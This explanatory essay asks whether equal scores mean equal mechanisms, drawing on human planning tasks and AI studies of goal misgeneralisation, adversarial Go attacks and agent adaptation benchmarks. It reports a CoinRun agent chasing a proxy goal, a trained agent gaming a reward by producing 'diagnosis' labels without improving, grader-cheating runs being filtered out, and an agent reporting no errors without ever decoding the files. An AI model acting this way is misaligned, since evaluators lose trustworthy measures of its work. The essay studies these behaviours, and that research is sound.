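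People did about as badly after the new reward in the avoided room as when the routes changed. The odds that they switched to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after a simple change in rewards as after a change in routes, and 1.9 times as high as after the new reward in the avoided room. This is good evidence against the slow planner, but the averages don't show whether each person combines two methods or different people rely on different ones. It is also still unclear how people acquire successor representations, according to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025).

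### How much one changed trial is worth

We can calculate the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio. The code-repair agent from earlier might trace each fault through the program, or it might recognise familiar faults and apply the usual fix. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results if the agent traces faults, divided by their probability if it applies the usual fix. We multiply our prior odds that it traces faults by this ratio to get our updated odds.

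Say that both hypotheses predict an 80% success rate on ordinary repairs. If the agent then completes another 50 of them, the likelihood ratio is

0.8⁵⁰ ÷ 0.8⁵⁰ = 1

The 50 successes should make us more confident that the agent can do ordinary repairs, but they don't change the relative odds of the two mechanisms.

Now the evaluator gives the agent five programs in which the usual fix is wrong. If the agent traces faults, it should still succeed 80% of the time, but if it applies the usual fix, it should succeed only 10% of the time. It repairs four of the five. The likelihood ratio is

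(0.8⁴ × 0.2) ÷ (0.1⁴ × 0.9) ≈ 910

Each success multiplies the odds by 8, and the one failure multiplies them by about 0.22. Even someone who had thought the tracing hypothesis a hundred times less likely than its rival should now favour it by about nine to one.

The figure of 910 depends on the predicted success rates. If an agent that applies the usual fix would succeed on 30% of the changed programs, perhaps because it tries a few alternatives when that fix fails, the ratio drops to about 14. The calculation also treats the five programs as independent, which they aren't if all five contain the same comment that reveals the right repair. A mechanism that nobody has thought of might also produce an 80% success rate on these programs, and the test would not help rule it out.

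### Imitations of planning in the two-step task

This problem arose with the two-step task, one of the most popular tests of human planning, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. A devaluation experiment changes the reward once, whereas the two-step task can provide evidence on every trial. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A usually leads to screen a and symbol B to screen b, but 30% of the time they lead to the opposite screen. The person then chooses one of two options on that screen and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so people have to keep learning.

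Suppose someone chooses A, lands on screen b by a rare transition, and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a win followed it. A planner raises its estimate for screen b, which B leads to more often than A does. If that estimate rises by 0.2, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the planner becomes more likely to switch to B.

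| Previous trial | Habit learner's tendency | Planner's tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Seventeen adults completed about 200 trials each, and their choices showed both habit and planning. They tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but the effect also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two strategies, the median weights were 61% for habit and 39% for planning.

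People's win rates couldn't have shown this. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best version of the habit learner won 55.8% of trials and the best planner 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in its own simulations that planning doesn't improve results on this task.

One way to tell the mechanisms apart is to change the task so that planning wins more often. Akam and colleagues simulated a version with fewer rare transitions, no choice on the second screen and a larger difference between the good screen and the bad one. The planner won 64.9% of trials and the habit learner 59.4%, but the habit learner's choices also began to look like planning. When the habit learner is much more likely to choose one symbol, that symbol is usually the right one, and the right symbol produces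 more wins on the usual screen and more losses on the rare one. The habit learner often repeats its choice after these outcomes because it was already likely to choose that symbol. Accounting for whether the previous choice was the right one removes this false sign of planning.

A learner could also imitate a planner by following a fixed rule, which is harder to detect. It would choose A after a win on screen a or a loss on screen b, and otherwise choose B. These choices match every entry in the planner's column, even though the learner never predicts where A and B lead. The two do differ over several trials, because the learner's choice depends only on the latest trial, while a planner's also depends on earlier wins and losses.

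Akam and colleagues then simulated a learner that uses wins and losses over many trials to estimate which screen is currently better, and makes a fixed choice based on that estimate. Its choices looked very similar to the planner's, and in the simplified task it won about as often. The researchers could tell the two apart by comparing how well each model fitted the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each to work with, whereas a typical person does about 200 trials and may not follow either model exactly.

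The people in the original studies may still have been planning. Researchers had told them how the task worked, and 200 trials leave little time to develop such a rule. Akam and colleagues were more concerned about animals, which often train for much longer. Conversely, a planner that chooses whole sequences of actions can look like a habit learner. Momennejad and colleagues point out that a successor learner makes the same predictions as a planner in the two-step task, because the routes never change.

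*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the usual and rare transitions occasionally swap. A learner that chooses A whenever screen a has been producing wins will go wrong when A starts leading to screen b, while a planner can learn the new route and adjust. This rules out simple imitations of planning, but Akam and colleagues acknowledge that a learner could still pass without planning if its fixed responses depended on both where wins had occurred and where each symbol had been leading. Researchers would need another test to distinguish that learner from a planner.

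## Do AI systems with the same score work in the same way?

Machine-learning researchers can investigate whether an AI system always learns a task in the same way. They train it repeatedly on the same data, check that the copies score alike on the usual test, and then give all the copies a second, different test.

### A hundred copies of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran this experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google. They fine-tuned 100 copies of it, training each one further to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies saw the same examples and differed only in the order of those examples and the starting values of a small final layer, both chosen at random.

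On a standard test of 9,815 sentence pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a diagnostic test in which shared words are misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. On pairs like this, the copies' scores ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

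A copy that answers "implies" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first would get 0% on the misleading pairs. The better copies relied less on this rule, but they hadn't mastered grammar. No copy scored above 4% on misleading pairs with a passive sentence, where guessing would have given 50%. The experiment shows that the copies had learned different things, but not that any of them understood sentence structure.

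Later work suggests that the copies do fall into two groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues tested which copies' weights could be gradually changed into each other's without the model performing worse along the way. This sorted the copies in essentially the same way as their scores on the misleading pairs.

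### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform equally well on new data similar to the training data. They repeated the BERT experiment, found the same instability, and showed that BERT's original training adds to it.

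Their simplest example is an epidemic. At the start, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average, so the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

The growth rate is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.5 and D = 2.5, so early case counts can't distinguish the two pairs. But the forecast share of the population infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), is about 15% for the first pair and 2% for the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the forecast depended on which value of D the fitting procedure happened to start from.

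The same paper reports this problem in image recognition. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier differed only in their random starting point. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A larger model trained on far more data was much more accurate on pixelated photographs (55.5% against 19.7%), and the standard deviation across its copies was lower, at 0.8 points. On photographs with altered contrast, however, the standard deviation was higher for the larger model (1.9 points) than for the standard one (0.8 points).

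Comparing copies doesn't reveal every bad solution. Copies disagree when the training data support several solutions equally well, but they share a fault that the data favour. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any well-trained copy would probably use it.

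### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to measure how well agents play levels they haven't seen. The player starts on the left, dodges obstacles and earns its only reward by touching a coin on the far right. An agent that looks for the coin and an agent that runs to the far right therefore earn the same reward in every level.

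In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one.

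Even the success rate with the coin moved can be misleading, because an agent may pick up the coin in passing. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time. A baseline agent, included to show how often a player gets the coin in passing, got it 55.50% of the time.

The agent could have been running to the right or heading for the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had trained together on the same levels but learned different substitutes for the coin.

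This problem was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. If an agent that ignores the coin always reaches the end and picks up a randomly placed coin 55% of the time, it still succeeds in 98% + 0.02 × 55% ≈ 99.1% of the training levels. The missing 0.9% would be hard to notice on a benchmark, but over millions of attempts, training can reinforce the small advantage of going for the coin.

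*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a different repair that also worked. Its agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and could then find coins anywhere in the level. But how much variation an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze with cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the cheese's usual corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region around it. In each case, the designers knew which feature to vary.

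### Directions without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a model that gives good directions has learned the map. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan written as lists of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, and another from random walks. To simulate detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of trips that remained valid.

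| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Without detours, the two models scored the same, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible. With one turn in ten replaced, that model almost always failed, while the random-walk model was unaffected. The models also differed in size and amount of training data, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but nobody could have predicted from their scores on ordinary trips that detours would affect them so differently.

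Vafa and colleagues also explain why a high share of legal turns is weak evidence of a map. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Its lack of a record leads to illegal moves only after a column fills up. As with Moore's sealed machines, it can take a long sequence of inputs to tell two states apart.

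The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same onward routes after both. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walk model scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

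For the random-walk model, that conclusion now looks wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model's internal activity and found an accurate map. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from this activity at least 90% of the time. When they changed the position encoded in the model, its next turn usually suited the new position, so the model was also using the map.

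Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad turns to the model losing track of where it is on the map. This happens especially late in a trip when the destination is still far away, and such positions make up about 0.1% of those in training. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the continuation test in which the model had located itself correctly at the end of both routes. Of these, 94 pairs still failed the test because the onward routes were difficult.

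Strengthening the model's signal for the correct intersection partly restored its performance. In a test that forced the model to take its least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, this raised its success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%.

The original conclusion holds up much better for the models trained on shortest routes. When Beckmann and colleagues examined a shortest-route model in the same way, they could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from its activity. The detour test correctly showed that the two kinds of model differ, but it couldn't show whether a failed trip came from a bad map or from poor use of a good one.

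### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be, and Isaac Newton later explained their motion with a law that also applies to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer also moves from prediction to such a law. The transformer was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

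They then trained the model further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best matched the model's predictions on five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, none of them Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

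This comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because the force depends on a planet's mass, which is hard to infer from its orbit. When a sun is much heavier than its planets, a light planet and one ten times as heavy follow nearly the same orbit. But the lack of information about mass doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the model could have worked out from the positions it had.

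Vafa and colleagues call their general method an inductive bias probe. They train a model on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, such as the positions of the pieces on a board, so the method doesn't rely on one formula. A model that has learned to use that state should treat two game histories alike if they lead to the same board, and usually differently if they don't.

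Models that nearly always chose legal moves in the board game Othello did poorly on this test. When the researchers trained them to reproduce the board, the boards they produced were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group together boards that allow the same moves, which is all that predicting the next legal move requires.

The Manhattan model complicates this explanation, because Beckmann and colleagues found that it also groups intersections by their legal turns but still distinguishes nearly all of them. The grouping helps, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same legal turns will probably still make a legal turn. So a model can organise its information around legal moves and still have an accurate map. The probe also measures what a model does after further training, which may not draw on all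 the information the model holds. Vafa and colleagues chose this method because people adapt such models to new tasks, where information that a model doesn't apply is of little use.

### Beating a champion and losing to a trick

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of the time.

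The attacker could consult KataGo's network during training, which an ordinary player can't do. But human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Separately trained programs share the weakness, so comparing their results would not have revealed it. KataGo is strong against normal opponents, but its win rate against them contained almost no information about these rings, because normal opponents don't try to create them.

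KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that retrained attackers still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version and 56% against the May 2024 version, even though the newer version searched much more deeply. The extra training made the attack harder but didn't remove the weakness. The same kind of repair worked much better in CoinRun, possibly because a coin can only vary in position, while a ring of stones can vary in size, shape and what it surrounds.

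### Would larger and more varied training settle it?

Training adjusts a system according to its outputs. In the simplest case, it minimises the average error

(1/n) × Σ error(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the system's output for example i and yᵢ is the correct answer. If two internal solutions give the same output on every training example, they have the same average error, and the data can't favour either. The outcome then depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples and which solution the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues suspect that running right is simply easier to learn than finding a coin.

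One could reply that this problem comes from small models and narrow data, and that a system with enough varied training would have to learn the real structure of its world. The strongest support comes from Beckmann and colleagues, who compared two models with the same architecture, one trained on slightly varied shortest routes through Manhattan and the other on random walks there. They could reliably read 17.1% of intersections from the first model's activity and 99.6% from the second's. The random-walk data, from Vafa and colleagues, also contained about three times as many routes, so quantity may have contributed, but Beckmann and colleagues consider the data the most important factor in what a model learns about its world.

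The orbit model is the best evidence on the other side. It learned from ten million different solar systems, but it could predict positions without calculating a force, so another ten million might not have helped. Vafa and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits. It could do so because Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's laws of motion into it, which restricted the possible solutions.

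Size doesn't reliably help either. Beckmann and colleagues' smaller random-walk model completed 96.7% of its test trips without an illegal turn, compared with 91.5% for the large one, although their internal maps were about equally good. Vafa and colleagues tested large language models on seating puzzles in 2024, and Llama-3 70B and Qwen 1.5 110B both solved 98%. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, Qwen was about twice as consistent as Llama in which further clues it accepted (0.53 against 0.25). GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 for consistency. Given what happened with the taxi model, these low scores don't prove that the models had no coherent picture of the seats.

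Varied training helps when it includes cases where the rival solutions give different answers. Moving the coin in a few training levels helped the CoinRun agents more than adding any number of new levels with the coin at the end. Today's agents train on a far wider range of tasks than any system described here, and success at a wide enough range of goals can, under certain conditions, guarantee that an agent has a model of its environment. But even the taxi model trained on 91 million random-walk routes gets lost on long trips that its training data almost never included. Beckmann and colleagues expect that adding such trips to the data would help.

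## Do successful AI agents adapt when their environment changes?

Suppose three agents each work through 100 episodes (separate attempts at similar tasks), the environment changes after the 50th, and all three average a 70% success rate. A brittle agent succeeds every time before the change and 40% of the time afterwards. A steady agent succeeds 70% of the time throughout. A recovering agent succeeds 90% of the time before the change, 10% of the time for the next 25 episodes, and 90% of the time after that.

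The averages match because each combines the agent's initial skill with what the change cost it. If P₀ is the success rate before the change and Pₜ the success rate in episode t, then over N episodes

average = P₀ − (1/N) × Σ (P₀ − Pₜ)

The sum is the number of successes the agent loses because of the change. It combines the depth and length of the drop, so a loss of 20 successes could come from a deep, short drop or a shallow, long one. Measuring depth and length separately distinguishes the two cases.

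| Measure | Brittle | Steady | Recovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the change | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Drop immediately after the change | 60 points | 0 | 80 points |
| Episodes until it recovers | Never does | None needed | 25 |
| Success rate in the last 25 episodes | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Successes lost | 30 | 0 | 20 |

Which agent is best depends on how often the environment changes. If it stays the same for 1,000 episodes after the change, the recovering agent averages 88%, well above the steady agent. If a similar change comes every 25 episodes, the recovering agent never gets above 10%.

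The adaptation gap is the success rate in the original environment minus the success rate on the same tasks after the change. For the recovering agent, the gap is 80 points over the first 25 episodes after the change and 40 points over all 50, so it is hard to interpret without the period it covers. Measuring recovery also takes many runs, because each run gives only one pass or fail per episode. Even with 20 copies of the agent run through the same sequence, a 90% success rate in a given episode has a standard error of about 7 points.

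Most benchmarks erase an agent's memory before each task, so the agent can't adapt from one task to the next. It can still adapt within a task if it notices a change and finds another way to finish.

### Breaking the plan but not the task

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests whether terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer, can adapt when their environment changes. A successful run often depends on conditions that the instructions don't mention. For example, an agent might save its work in a particular folder, assuming it has permission to write there. If someone makes the folder read-only, the instructions and the grader stay the same and the task is still possible, but the agent has to restore its access first.

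The researchers' system, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), creates such changes automatically. GPT-5.5 does all the work:

1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. It reads these runs and a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind them. They concern what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do and how the environment responds.
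3. It proposes five changes for each relevant kind of assumption. AGNI removes duplicates and changes that would be hard to build or would hardly affect the agent's behaviour.
4. It builds each changed environment and writes an adapted solution. The adapted solution has to pass, and the original solution has to fail.
5. It attempts the changed task eight times and has to succeed at least once.
6. It reads the new runs. Every success has to involve a real response to the change, and AGNI rejects the task if any run tries to cheat the grader.

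In one task, the agent has to count the error messages in a set of log files. In the changed version, the files contain the same text in a different encoding, so the usual search finds nothing and reports no fault. One GPT-5.4-mini run checked the zero counts by inspecting the files, then decoded them. A GPT-5.5 run kept searching the same way and concluded that there were no error messages. In another task, the usual command for keeping a server running in the background stops working. One GPT-5.4-mini run read the error log and started the server without that command, while another run of the same model kept trying it.

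### Seven models on original and changed tasks

The researchers chose 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from Endless Terminals (they call these pairs ET-eval), 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each version five times in the same harness. Average success on ET-eval fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 30.7 points. It fell from 63.6% to 37.6% on TB-Lite, a gap of 26.0 points, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on Terminal-Bench 2, a gap of 16.5 points when calculated before rounding. The table shows the results for ET-eval.

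| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Changed ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 0.66 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 0.37 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 0.49 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 0.37 |

GPT-5.4-mini leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks but trails it by 12 on the changed ones, so anyone choosing between them by their original scores would pick the model that does worse after the change. The order also reverses on Terminal-Bench 2, where GPT-5.4-mini falls from 75.9% to 46.6% and DeepSeek from 66.0% to 54.0%. Reasoning effort probably doesn't explain the reversal, because GPT-5.4-mini ran at high effort and DeepSeek with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4-mini did worse at low effort, succeeding on only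 41.5% of the changed ET-eval tasks.

A model that does much better than another on the original tasks will probably do better on the changed ones too, but the original scores are a poor guide when two models are close. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between original and changed scores, calculated from the published results, is about 0.79 on ET-eval, about 0.89 on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1 (exactly the same order) on TB-Lite.

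The gap can be misleading when the original score is low, because it can't be larger than that score. On Terminal-Bench 2, Kimi-2.6 and GPT-OSS-120B have similar gaps of 12.4 and 14.7 points. But Kimi-2.6 started at 73.8% and lost about a sixth of its successes, while GPT-OSS-120B started at 28.0% and lost more than half.

### What the selection of tasks does to the gap

Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original solution fail. Their gaps therefore measure how much performance drops when a change breaks a working plan, not after a typical software update. If only one update in ten breaks the plan and the others do no harm, a gap of 30.7 points becomes an average drop of about 3 points per update. A language model rated 72% of the changes as recognisable real-world conditions or better, but that rating doesn't measure how often they occur.

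GPT-5.5 also helped build the test, which could bias its result in either direction. AGNI removed every changed task that GPT-5.5 failed in all eight attempts, including any that another model could have solved. But the changes target assumptions from GPT-5.5's own runs, so models that work differently might have avoided them. The researchers checked and found that the other models rarely did. Those models used the affected part of the environment in at least 90% of their runs on changed tasks, and at most 2.7% of their successes avoided it.

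GPT-5.4-mini's result also needs some caution, because the researchers used its scores, along with those of a weaker model, to choose tasks with a range of difficulties and drops. This may have made its gap larger or smaller than it would have been on randomly selected tasks.

### Seeing a problem and solving it

When the researchers used the instructions to tell the models about the change, but not how to deal with it, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap on ET-eval, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1%. Much of the loss therefore comes from having to discover the change during the task. The remaining gap suggests that agents sometimes can't work around a problem even when they know about it.

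An agent can notice that something is wrong without discovering what changed. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label when the agent in each run recognised a problem, identified its cause and successfully changed its approach. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised a problem about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5%, compared with 55.3% for Grok-4.20, and found a working alternative in 77.5%, compared with 47.1%.

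Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. Grok did so at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-mini didn't do so often, but after one such repetition it tried the same approach again half the time, compared with 6% for Kimi-2.6. This may help explain why GPT-5.4-mini's score fell so much more than Kimi's, despite starting slightly higher. Repeating failed approaches has little effect on the original tasks because the first approach usually works.

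The same model that built the tests also produced these labels, which describe what happened but don't establish why. For example, models that adapted well also took more turns on the changed tasks, but that may be because repairs take several turns, not because persistence leads to repairs.

### Training two models to the same score

The clearest evidence that an agent can succeed at tasks without adapting to changes comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They trained one copy on 8,000 ordinary tasks, another on the same set with half the tasks replaced by changed versions, and a third on both versions of 4,000 tasks. The results are for ET-eval, whose tasks did not appear in training.

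| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half of the tasks replaced | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Same tasks in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |

The copies in the second and third rows started from the same model and have almost the same success rate on the original tasks, but one succeeds on the changed tasks two and a half times as often as the other.

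Ordinary training made the model better at the tasks without making it much better or worse at adapting. Its success rate on changed tasks rose by 4 points but remained about a fifth of its rate on original tasks. The gap between the two rates widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points, which would make training look harmful if the gap were the only measure.

Practice on changed tasks may partly teach a model what AGNI's changes look like, since the same system produced the training and test sets. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, practice raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also improved on the changed ET-eval tasks, from 24.6% to 35.5%.

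The researchers then trained a model to label each action as, for example, an inspection, a diagnosis or a revision. This raised its success on changed tasks to 37.9%. Rewarding particular actions worked less well. With one such reward, the model soon followed 88.2% of failures with an action labelled as a diagnosis or revision, up from 31.5%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. It had learned to produce the labels, and many more of its commands failed. An evaluator who counted diagnoses in the trajectory would have judged it the better agent.

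### Why changed formats did little harm

Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents were close to the maximum score for robustness to environmental changes. GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, kept only 77% of its original success rate on ET-eval. The two results are compatible because Rabanser and colleagues changed names and formats, and the agents' strategies still worked. If a flight record calls a field "departure_time" instead of "departs", an agent that reads the record can carry on as before. AGNI would reject such a change if the original solution still worked.

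The first result is somewhat reassuring for a company that expects only new field names, but the company shouldn't expect the same robustness if a command disappears or a folder becomes read-only. Because databases, tools and formats change over time, Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeatedly testing agents already in use and using benchmarks that can generate new variations.

### Agents that ignore the answer

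AGNI puts an obstacle in the agent's way. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) instead left a complete solution where the agent would probably find it. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, they placed the solution in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as managing emails and calendars, they added a command described as returning the complete solution.

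| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

The ranges cover three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A with extra training. With the solution available, gpt-oss-120b's success rate on AppWorld rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%. In a separate test on SWE-bench Verified, naming the file "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" didn't make the model more likely to open it.

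The models could use the solution when someone pointed it out. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened or ran the file in 37% of runs, in 53% when a message asked it to reflect on what it had just seen, and in 95% when the instructions told it to run the file. A language model that read the runs found no case in which an agent avoided the solution because it suspected a trap. Agents usually didn't mention the solution in their written reasoning.

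It is debatable whether ignoring the file is a fault. Evaluators usually count looking up an answer as cheating, and a careful programmer might not want to run an unexplained script. The models didn't write that they were suspicious of the file, but they may still have ignored it for one of these reasons, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its choice. Failure to adapt in AGNI is easier to interpret because an agent can't finish the task without dealing with the change. The models are also well behind the current best, and gpt-oss-120b did badly on AGNI too.

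The experiment still shows that a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean an agent has become more attentive to its environment. When Engländer and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b an editing tool in addition to the command line, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified with the solution present rose from 46.9% to 50.9%, but the share of runs in which it used the solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3%. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, instructing the model to explore and investigate every file increased both its use of the solution and its success rate on the original tasks.

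### When the environment doesn't wait

In AGNI, the environment is already different when the agent starts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which events also occur while the agent is working. The agent uses a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. In one task, it arranges to view a property with a friend and has to update the calendar if she suggests another time. In another, it asks colleagues who will order a cab and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

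GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the highest overall score, 42.1%. It completed 79.6% of the search tasks and 69.2% of those that required a series of actions, but only 40.4% of those that required it to adapt to new events. These figures come from different tasks, so the differences between them don't measure an adaptation gap. The instructions also often specify what to do if something changes, as in the calendar example, whereas an agent in AGNI has to find that out itself.

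GPT-5 completed none of the tasks that tested timing, but it completed 34.4% of them when Froger and colleagues paused the simulated clock while it generated its answers. It could therefore do about a third of these tasks, but not quickly enough. Lowering its reasoning effort improved its timing score slightly, to 2.3% at low effort and 5.2% at minimal effort, but made its results much worse on most other tasks. An ordinary benchmark, where nothing happens until the agent acts, would have shown the benefit of the extra reasoning but not the harm caused by the delay.

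The newest of these models are from 2025, and later ones may do considerably better. An average score would again hide a reversal in the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Kimi-K2 on search (57.7% against 36.0%) and on series of actions (39.2% against 34.2%), but Kimi-K2 adapted better to new events (24.0% against 17.5%).

### Learning from one episode to the next

To behave like the recovering agent at the start, a system has to carry something over from earlier episodes, such as notes or updated weights. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, argues that current language-model agents explore by sampling actions from a fixed distribution, and don't use the results to build a model of their environment or improve their predictions. If that is right, a second attempt may succeed where the first failed, but only because the agent happened to try something else.

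A reliable note could prevent many repeated failures. Suppose an agent would complete every task in its original environment, but gets past a new obstacle on only 60% of its attempts. If it starts afresh each time, it will fail about 40 of the next 100 tasks. If it writes down the solution the first time it succeeds and always follows the note, it will fail about 0.7 tasks on average (0.4 ÷ 0.6). AGNI's experiment with disclosed changes gives a rough idea of how much a note describing only the change might help, since telling agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the gap. A note that also contained the solution might recover more.

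To find out whether an agent learns in this way, an evaluator could give several groups of copies the same tasks in random order, so that easier tasks after a change aren't mistaken for recovery. One group would keep its memory and face a change in its environment halfway through. A second would face the same change but lose its memory after every episode, which would show how well the agent adapts without learning across episodes. A third would keep its memory in an unchanged environment, to show whether the agent improves with practice even without a change. The evaluator could then compare the groups' success rates episode by episode.

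Reversing the change later in the series would also be useful. An agent that keeps following an outdated note could do worse than one with no memory, even in the environment where it first succeeded.

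## When does behaviour determine what an agent has learned about its world?

Changing an agent's environment shows how the agent responds to that particular change. Evaluators would often prefer to predict the response from the agent's behaviour in its current environment. To do so, they need to know what the agent has learned about its world. Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems about when this can be inferred from behaviour and when it can't.

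### A medical AI and a second drug

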